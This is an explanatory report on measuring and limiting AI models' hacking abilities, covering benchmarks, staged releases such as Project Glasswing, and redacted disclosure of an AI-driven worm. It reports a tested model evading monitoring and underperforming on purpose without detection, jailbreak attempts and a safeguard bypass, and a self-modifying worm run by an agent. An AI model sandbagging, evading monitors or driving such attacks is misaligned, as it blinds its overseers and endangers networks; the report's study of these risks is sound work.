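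OpenAI refers to such studies for laboratory work in biology. For cyberattacks, its system card relies on automated tests and expert assessments. These are good evidence of what attacks the model can carry out alone, but poor evidence of how much it helps a beginner, since someone who doesn't know what to ask for may get much less from it.

### Epoch AI's review of Mythos

A company or its critics can choose whichever tests support their case. Epoch AI tried to address this problem by combining about fifteen tests, mostly about building exploits, into one index. Such methods estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so they can compare models that did not all take the same tests.

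Epoch AI also adjusted scores for tasks that nobody can complete. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws let an attacker take control, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum score. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all tasks but 27% of that maximum.

Since early 2025, the best models' scores on the index had risen along a roughly straight line. Mythos Preview reached a score about seven months before the trend would have, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five, so Mythos was probably better, but it is unclear by how much. A lead in months also can't be converted into a number of extra attacks.

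The index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws. In June, Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws that was still hard enough for the best models, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had published. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just as Mythos Preview reached selected companies. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of free use, and people who search much harder will find more flaws, perhaps even with an older model. The start-up AISLE says that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

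cURL, whose maintainers had already used several AI tools to check their code, was a harder test. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. Those tools had gone first and removed the flaws they could find, which left fewer for Mythos. Still, a much better tool should have found serious flaws that the others had missed, unless hardly any remained.

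Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in finding flaws came mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are dangerous. The cURL maintainers said there were few false alarms, although four of the five findings were wrong.

Newer tests compare models on the same unknown flaws. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, and the maintainers did not know about the flaws in 21 of them. Astra succeeded against ten and GPT-5.6 Sol against one. But a model must both find and exploit a flaw to succeed, so this test does not isolate the skill of finding flaws either.

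### What an attacker can add after the test

A developer tests a model with a limited budget and a particular harness. Attackers can keep improving their own harnesses, which is easy in computer security because they can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measures how much difference this makes.

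The researchers started with a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and a published harness. They allowed a hypothetical attacker five kinds of improvement: more attempts at each task, more steps per attempt, instructions that the model rewrites after a failure, further training on the model's own successful solutions, and a redesign of the agent's working method. The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside advice. The tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of puzzles from a high-school competition. After removing ten that could not be solved, the researchers used 54 to improve the agent and kept 36 for the final test.

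The attacker could use a single H100, a processor built for AI, for eight hours and raise the agent's success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting point. For example, an agent that had solved half the puzzles would then solve over 70%.

Repeated attempts are the simplest of the five. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is estimated as:

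pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 3 of 12 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 25%, but pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or 84%. Wei and colleagues stress that which figure to use depends on the target. Attackers who study a program on their own machine can start again after every failure, as users of the invented team's program could. They may have only one attempt against a login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses.

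The model and the puzzles are now far behind the state of the art, but AISI has seen similar effects in newer models. AISI limits each attempt in its tests of individual skills to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks, and without the limit it always solved the sixth too. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens. These results cover larger token budgets but not further training, which requires control of the model's parameters and is therefore a greater concern with open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

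Developers also keep changing a model while others test it. AISI's first published results for Mythos Preview came from an earlier version than the one selected companies received. A model might also hide its ability. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI did not find that Astra does this unprompted, but it treats all the test scores as a lower bound on what the model can do.

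### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. For example, in Irregular's tests, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on small exercises in attacking networks, but Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges on real software. Epoch AI thinks saturated tests also explain why some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

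The highest possible score on a test can be below 100%. About 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so 95% may be the highest score a model can reach.

Saturation also makes progress harder to estimate. AISI measures the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, including one that takes an expert about 12 hours, so AISI could no longer tell where the model's limit was.

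Tests now saturate within months. Mythos Preview took full control on about half of the flaws in ExploitBench in May 2026, and by September Astra scored 100% even with the shortest reasoning time OpenAI tried. OpenAI has retired two older tests for this reason. Kovacs (2026) noted in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that AISI's replacement for its older ranges lasted no longer. A saturated test is still an easy way to check whether a smaller model has reached a known level, but a developer can't use it to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one.

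### Why a high score can exaggerate the danger

Memory may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, because the flaws are old and the model may have been trained on descriptions of them. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it used two previously unknown flaws.

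Testers often switch off protections that a real target would have. One of Astra's successful attacks in Irregular's tests was on a browser with its sandbox turned off. The sandbox keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer, and an attacker would need a second flaw to get past it in an ordinary browser.

Many tests also leave out the need to avoid detection. Irregular tests this, and Astra scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its large improvement in breaking in was not matched by a similar improvement in staying hidden. A company that watches its network closely may therefore be safer than the headline results suggest.

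Most of these scores also measure a model without its safeguards. On OpenAI's set of prompts meant to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious customer would have to get past those refusals and the company's monitoring, although one who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

### From scores to safeguards

Developers set thresholds in advance so that they don't have to decide how much danger is too much when a finished model is waiting for release. The three leading American companies do this differently for cyberattacks:

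| Company | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Critical": without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad goal | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |
| Google DeepMind | "Cyber uplift level 1": the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A written case that release is safe, and stronger protection of the parameters against theft |
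| Anthropic | None in its main safety policy; a separate framework grades cyber ability in tiers | The main policy ties no safeguards to cyber ability |

OpenAI's threshold describes what the model can do, so tests can address it fairly directly, but they don't settle whether a model meets it. For some biology tests OpenAI names an approximate pass mark, such as the score of a strong human expert, but its system card gives none for cyberattacks. The decision about Astra therefore rested on judgement, and the main difficulty was deciding what counted as "many". OpenAI's experts had broken one browser and one operating system. Irregular had found serious flaws in several other products but saw no success against fully hardened targets.

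OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model before it had determined whether the model had reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that the model had reached the level. Treating doubt as a reason for controls is sensible when tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, and here it delayed that work by a few weeks.

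Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a lower "alert threshold" that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. If it does, experts examine how close the model is to the actual limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the limit, according to the model card that ConductAtlas quotes. Because the limit concerns expected harm, Google has to estimate the number of attackers and the damage they would do, which involves the same uncertainty as the damage formula. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the framework for depending on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

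Google measures a model's added harm against a world without generative AI, which gives a larger figure than a comparison with the tools attackers already have. At a later stage, though, it also considers what other public models can do, and it may accept a release because a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Every company could make this argument, and Shevlane and Dafoe raise the same objection to publishing research on the grounds that others will publish it anyway.

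The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but without a threshold it is harder for outsiders to check whether the company will do the same next time. A separate document that Anthropic published to comply with Californian law does cover cyberattacks.

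Anthropic also sorts requests to its public model, Claude Fable 5, into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and harmless ones, and the model's safeguards treat each group differently, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. Anthropic considers timing when it rates how serious a way around those safeguards is. SecurityBrief UK describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A model that found the flaw before its disclosure would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it today gives them nothing because ordinary scanners can do the same.

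## What does releasing an AI model in stages achieve?

Releasing a model in stages is meant to give defenders time to prepare before attackers get the full version. The developer starts with a weaker model, a small group of users or heavy restrictions, and widens access later. Timing changes how dangerous an ability is, as it did with Log4Shell.

### What the extra time is for

Between stages, the developer can watch how people misuse the current version, and defenders can repair the software that attackers would target with the next one. If something goes wrong, the developer can cancel the next stage or, in some cases, withdraw the current version.

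Watching for misuse works only if the people who would misuse the model have access to it and leave traces. A trial among approved security companies reveals little about what criminals would do. A weak version can also be falsely reassuring, because it may be useless for an attack that a stronger version makes easy.

Releasing a model in stages gives defenders time to prepare, but this helps only if they use it. Suppose a new model could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers will have a similar model in eight weeks. If maintainers fix 50 flaws a week, 600 will remain when attackers get their model. If they fix only five a week, 960 will remain and the delay will have achieved very little. The benefit also depends on the restriction holding for those eight weeks and on no rival releasing an equally capable model without safeguards during that time.

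Developers can withdraw a model only while they control it, because downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep working. The hypothetical team could let 20 approved testers use its program as a service and shut the service down at the first sign of trouble. If it gave each tester a copy instead, one careless tester could make the program permanently public.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of writing. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abuse. It therefore published only a small version at first, and released larger ones over the next nine months:

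| Date in 2019 | Size of the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion, the full model |

Anyone could download these versions, so OpenAI could pause between releases but not withdraw one. Between releases, it looked for signs that people were planning misuse and gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 and that of the next largest version 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

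In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich had announced that he would publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a full-size copy and estimated that training one cost about $50,000. By then OpenAI had kept the public from getting a model of that size for about six months. It released its own almost eleven weeks after the copy.

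With the final release, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Critics had accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of making its results hard to check, and nine months without visible misuse seemed to support them. Defenders could point to the research on detection and to other groups that had adopted staged release. Neither side can show what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. GPT-2 also tended to become incoherent in longer texts, so the lack of visible misuse is weak evidence of how people would use a much better model.

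### Mythos Preview and its first users

Seven years later, Anthropic staged its release of Claude Mythos Preview by user instead of by model size. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported on 7 April 2026 that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. This ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from training specifically for the task.

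Some of the company's engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a computer remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. This is more relevant to misuse than most test scores because it suggests the model helps people who could not have done the work themselves. But engineers at an AI company know how to program and direct a model, so the result may not apply to beginners.

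Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, which find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of varied inputs. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now routinely use them to protect open-source software. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could gain more in the short run if AI companies release these models carelessly.

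Anthropic therefore started with organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It intended to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and later to release a model of the same class as Mythos Preview with improved safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

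### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total.

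The record is more complete for open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the number of flaws reported by 22 May, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the number fixed. The latest figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November:

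| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the number without a known fix rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At the average pace of fixes between the two dates, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. By May, some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down.

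The backlog may be smaller than it looks, because many of the reports are recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some of them may not describe real flaws, although outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the figures about five months after the launch. The dashboard counted 421 fixed flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger, which commits the company to each finding before it reveals the details, listed only 202. The ledger's infrequent updates may explain part of the gap. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

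He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same flaws those ratings. This agrees fairly well with Anthropic's May figures, in which reviewers confirmed the severity of 62% of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Counts of serious flaws that rely on the model's ratings are therefore probably much too high.

### A leak on the first day

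Some unapproved users also got access to Mythos Preview. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. Two weeks later they still had access, though they had reportedly not used it for attacks. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that they had the model before CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

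David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought such a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of employees at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must have broken in, but that was a guess, since the Discord group's access shows only that outsiders could get in. Mythos Preview ran on hosted computers, so the intruders could use the model but didn't have a copy of it, and Anthropic could cut them off once it knew about them.

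### Fable 5 and its withdrawal after three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 for help with hacking, separate AI systems called classifiers detect the request and pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. They do the same for most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. Mythos 5 answers security questions that Fable 5 does not.

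A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. For Fable 5, Anthropic gave up some precision by setting the classifiers to block many harmless requests, although fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside testers working for rewards had not found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, but AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial.

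On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the approved defenders. Mythos 5 returned to some American organisations on 26 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

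The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave attackers nothing new, because all eight other models the company tried could write the same code. That is good evidence that this result provided almost no uplift, but it doesn't show whether the technique would have worked on harder tasks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

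The company then proposed a scale that rates jailbreaks by how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they unlock, how much effort an attack still takes and how easily others could find the technique. Such a scale could have helped both sides in June, when they had no agreed way to decide whether the bypass justified a withdrawal.

The general release also tested how well the safeguards held up against attempts to get around them. The restricted stage could not test this because the Glasswing partners' version lacked those safeguards.

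### OpenAI's verified access

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public around 23 April, with safeguards, and relaxes them for people whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and shows how each responds to requests involving a published flaw:

| Version | Users | Response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Refuses to write an exploit, but offers help with detecting and fixing the flaw |
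| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Writes a demonstration exploit, but will not use it on a live system |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group that passes stricter checks | Prepares a test attack on a live system |

OpenAI trained the third version mainly to refuse less, and doesn't intend it to be much more capable than the first. A criminal who stole an account would get the same privileges, so individuals with the most permissive access have had to use phishing-resistant logins since 1 June. Checking a user's identity doesn't establish that they have permission to attack a particular system, and OpenAI says wider access depends on better ways of verifying that permission.

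In the spring, Neowin contrasted OpenAI, which was opening an earlier security model to thousands of developers, with Anthropic, which was limiting Mythos Preview to a few companies. Their approaches have since become more alike. On 6 October Anthropic announced three levels of verified access that security teams can apply for, and said that the Glasswing partners would move into one of them.

### Did GPT-5.5 show that the restriction was unnecessary?

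GPT-5.5 appeared about two weeks after Mythos Preview and did nearly as well in AISI's tests. The Decoder reported that the difference between their scores on expert puzzles was within the margin of error. In the first round of tests on the simulated company network, GPT-5.5 took full control in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

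This is a better argument against keeping Mythos Preview restricted in May than against restricting it in April. When Anthropic made its decision, no public model had reached that level. Once GPT-5.5 was out, attackers without access to Mythos Preview had an alternative, so a general release would have added less to what they could do.

However, the public version of GPT-5.5 was not an equivalent alternative, because its safeguards blocked much of this work. Anthropic thought its own safeguards were not yet good enough. AISI also found a difference in ability, since only the newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's networks.

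If no serious attack had followed the release of GPT-5.5, that would not prove Anthropic had been too cautious, because the safeguards might have worked or attackers might have needed longer to build tools around the model. More useful evidence would be a count of attacks that investigators could trace to GPT-5.5, or a measurement of how often determined users got past its safeguards.

### How long did the head start last?

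If rivals catch up within months, a restriction only postpones the danger. Anthropic accepts this, and wants defenders to use the delay. Its length depends on what kind of access an attacker needs:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 with safeguards | About 23 April | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Moonshot AI plans to have released the parameters of Kimi K3 | 27 July | 16 weeks |
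| The parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro become public | November | About 7 months |

Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about two weeks over attackers who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, and about seven months over attackers who needed a model without effective safeguards. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so both periods were slightly longer.

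Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, although TechInformed reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its release therefore did not end the head start. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks but may still be worse at finding new flaws. If so, the head start in finding them has lasted longer.

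Seven months is close to earlier forecasts, including Anthropic's. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones and could match Mythos Preview by November or sooner. AISI had found that open-weight models were only four to five months behind on individual hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025, but warned that this did not show when they would match Mythos Preview. The Decoder noted that the gap was wider on simulated networks.

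Whether the delay was long enough depends on who had to fix the flaws. Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws within about two weeks of the announcement, before GPT-5.5 came out. By November, when an open-weight model of similar ability became available, open-source maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Another seven months of restriction would help them little without more people to check reports and write fixes.

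### Large companies first

Project Glasswing gave large technology companies the best tool first, and IAPS worries that this left out organisations that needed more help. Most of the free use went to large companies, while direct donations to open-source groups totalled $4 million. Few volunteers could afford to run Mythos Preview, which cost roughly five times as much as Opus 4.6. The original group also seemed to exclude the main makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. Repairs are especially slow in that sector. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations in which only 15% patched such equipment at least once a month.

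Anthropic answers that these companies maintain software that everybody uses. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a dental practice gets the fix without needing an AI model or anyone who can read code. A general release in April would have given both the practice and criminals access to Mythos Preview, and the criminals would have been better able to use it.

This argument is weaker for software that only one organisation uses, such as a hospital's booking system or the controls of a local waterworks, because no Glasswing partner was going to check it. The June expansion brought in some suppliers of such systems, and Anthropic also sells a tool that uses its public models to search a customer's code for flaws. Customers fixed over 2,100 flaws with the tool in its first three weeks. But the tool is for business customers with their own programmers, and Fable 5 passes most security questions to a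 weaker model. Small organisations without verified access therefore still have less capable tools than the large companies got in April.

### Are the warnings publicity?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that the model finds flaws better than others do. He also objected that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing the details. GPT-2's critics had made similar complaints, and a company does benefit when people believe its product is uniquely powerful.

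Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, agreed that such warnings attract attention but thought the caution was justified. He checked one of Anthropic's claims against the public code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a recent fix among lines about 27 years old, as Anthropic had described. He also quoted a Linux maintainer who, like cURL's maintainers, had begun to receive good AI-written reports. Such reports show that AI can find real flaws, but not that Mythos Preview is much better at finding them than other models. Epoch AI's review found stronger evidence of an advance in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

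Restricting access to a model makes Anthropic's claims harder to check, because independent researchers cannot run the same tests. The company publishes the details of each flaw once the disclosure period ends, so outsiders can gradually compare them with what other models find in the same code. Outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic and its partners for flaws that remain secret and for most of what the partners found in their own software.

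## What can be left out of a paper while still proving the result?

When researchers publish an attack without its dangerous parts, readers must take more on trust the more is held back. Anthropic has the same problem. Researchers can redact a paper and also use cryptography to support some claims about what they kept secret.

### A worm described only in part

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked whether an AI agent could drive a worm that works out a different attack for each machine it reaches. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of exploits, so defenders could stop them by patching the flaws those exploits used. The agent used an open-weight model, which no company can switch off.

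The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and planted at least one common weakness in each. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. Because the worm could change its own code, the researchers inspected the machines directly as well as checking its logs.

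The network was an easy target because it had no defensive software and every machine could reach every other. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half the machines, whereas WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days. The experiment is good evidence that such a worm can exist, but weak evidence of how far one would get in a well-defended company.

### What the researchers did before release

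Guan and colleagues began by giving their worm no means of avoiding detection or covering its tracks, because it did not have to hide for them to answer their question. This is more reliable than redaction in one respect, since nobody can leak code that was never written. But they warn that an attacker could use the same kind of AI to add concealment later.

Because the worm can use many different flaws, there was no single vendor to warn. The researchers instead consulted several offices of the University of Toronto and told several Government of Canada bodies about the threat. These conversations influenced how they contained the worm, reviewed the manuscript, planned access and chose what to publish. The ethics statement does not include the officials' advice, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone wanted to withhold more.

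The researchers then edited the paper and set different levels of access for different parts of the work:

| Part of the work | Who can get it |
|---|---|
| Results and an outline of the design | Everyone |
| Test network and containment practices | Everyone, once the paper is formally published |
| The worm's code, settings and experimental data | The research team, and later approved researchers |

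In June 2026 the paper was still under peer review, and the university was working out how to vet applicants. Outsiders can't rerun the experiment through that process until it exists.

### The rule for cutting a detail

For each detail, Guan and colleagues weighed whether it would help someone make malware faster against how much removing it would hurt other researchers' understanding of the threat. Some decisions are easy. The names of the computers that hosted the experiment can be left out because they are useless to readers. The average spread has to stay because it is the main result.

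It is hard to decide whether to publish details that both attackers and researchers would want, and the most important omission in this paper is one of these. Earlier studies had found small AI models too weak for such attacks. Guan and colleagues conclude that a good harness can make up for much of that weakness, but they withheld much of the harness. Other researchers therefore have better evidence that the worm spread than of why it did, because they can't run the natural test of the explanation, which is to remove one component and see whether the worm still spreads.

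The rule also doesn't specify how much each consideration should count, so two careful teams could cut different things from the same paper. Guan and colleagues want the field to agree on common criteria for redaction and access. Biologists had a similar argument when a US advisory board asked for cuts to two papers on H5N1 bird flu.

Readers can still check some parts of a redacted paper. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, and Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) reported "nearly three-quarters", but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm identified, gives 73.8%, so the researchers probably used the wrong total. The mistake is small and doesn't affect the 61.8% figure, but readers can find it only because the paper gives the averages behind the percentages. Such numbers are of little use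 to an attacker, which is a good reason to leave them in.

Leaving out the code makes broad claims harder to check. The title of the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* goes well beyond what was tested, which was 33 machines with planted weaknesses. Without the code, outsiders can't try the worm on other machines to see how much of the title's claim is true.

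### An earlier paper without its prompts

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested AI agents on 15 publicly known flaws. An agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when given a description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. Agents using the other models exploited none.

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, rejects the conclusion. In the copy of his essay on the website CTFIOT, he notes that the researchers did not release their prompts (the instructions that steer the model), the agent's code or the model's outputs. He also points out that the agent could search the web, which he calls critical.

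The web search matters because people often publish exploit code for known flaws. An agent that finds such code and runs it has shown much less skill than one that writes its own. The agent's outputs would probably have shown which of these happened, and the researchers might have been able to release them with the working attack code removed. Later experiments, such as Anthropic's test on 39 patches, show that AI models can now write such exploits, but not whether GPT-4 did so in 2024.

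### Proving that a document existed

A researcher who can't yet publish a flaw can use a hash commitment to prove later that they knew about it today. They run a document describing the flaw through a hash function, a public calculation that turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint. The same document always gives the same fingerprint, but nobody has a practical way to recover the document from the fingerprint or to make a different document that matches it. The researcher publishes the fingerprint now and the document after the flaw is fixed. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check that the fingerprints match.

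Carlini and colleagues used hash commitments in April 2026, when maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found. They published 15 hashes of reports and exploits for targets such as browsers, operating systems and a phone's lock screen. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever had to fix it.

They acknowledge that a fingerprint proves nothing about what is in the file, which could be empty. Readers can judge a finding only once they have the document. The 15 documents cover only a small, hand-picked sample of the thousands of serious flaws the company said it had found. A dishonest team could also publish fingerprints of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Readers can guard against this by counting the fingerprints whose files are never released.

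An outsider can also work out a short or predictable document from its fingerprint by hashing likely guesses until one matches. If the invented team published the fingerprint of a single sentence about the missing check in the image application, a rival might well guess the sentence. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string to the document before hashing it.

### Proving a result without showing it

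A zero-knowledge proof can convince readers that a claim about a secret is true without revealing the secret. The security company Trail of Bits gives a simple example in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Someone runs a public program that adds two secret numbers and gets 5. The proof convinces anyone that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but does not reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

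Google used such a proof in March 2026 for research on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic and Bitcoin. A large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography, but nobody has built one yet. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) designed circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, that would break it with about a twentieth of the qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) in earlier hardware estimates.

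The researchers wanted people to know how urgently this cryptography needs replacing, but did not want to give attackers the circuits. Software embargoes usually last a few months, and the researchers argued that a weakness this hard to fix justifies a longer delay. They also worried that an unsupported claim could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) thought the approach reasonable for a disclosure problem with "no good precedent".

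The proof covers the step of the attack that needs the most computation, called point addition. Google published a program that runs a circuit on 9,024 test inputs, checks the answers and counts the qubits and operations. The program derives the inputs from the circuit itself, so the researchers could not simply choose easy ones. They ran it on their secret circuits and published a proof that the circuits had passed. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have about a 0.01% chance of passing all 9,024 tests. Rarer errors hardly matter, because the attack works with a circuit that is right on most inputs.

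Anyone who checks the proof learns that Google has a circuit of the stated size that passes these tests. The proof does not cover how Google gets from this one operation to the resources needed for the whole attack, or the assumptions about future hardware behind its estimate that breaking a key could take about nine minutes. Readers also have to trust the program that does the checking.

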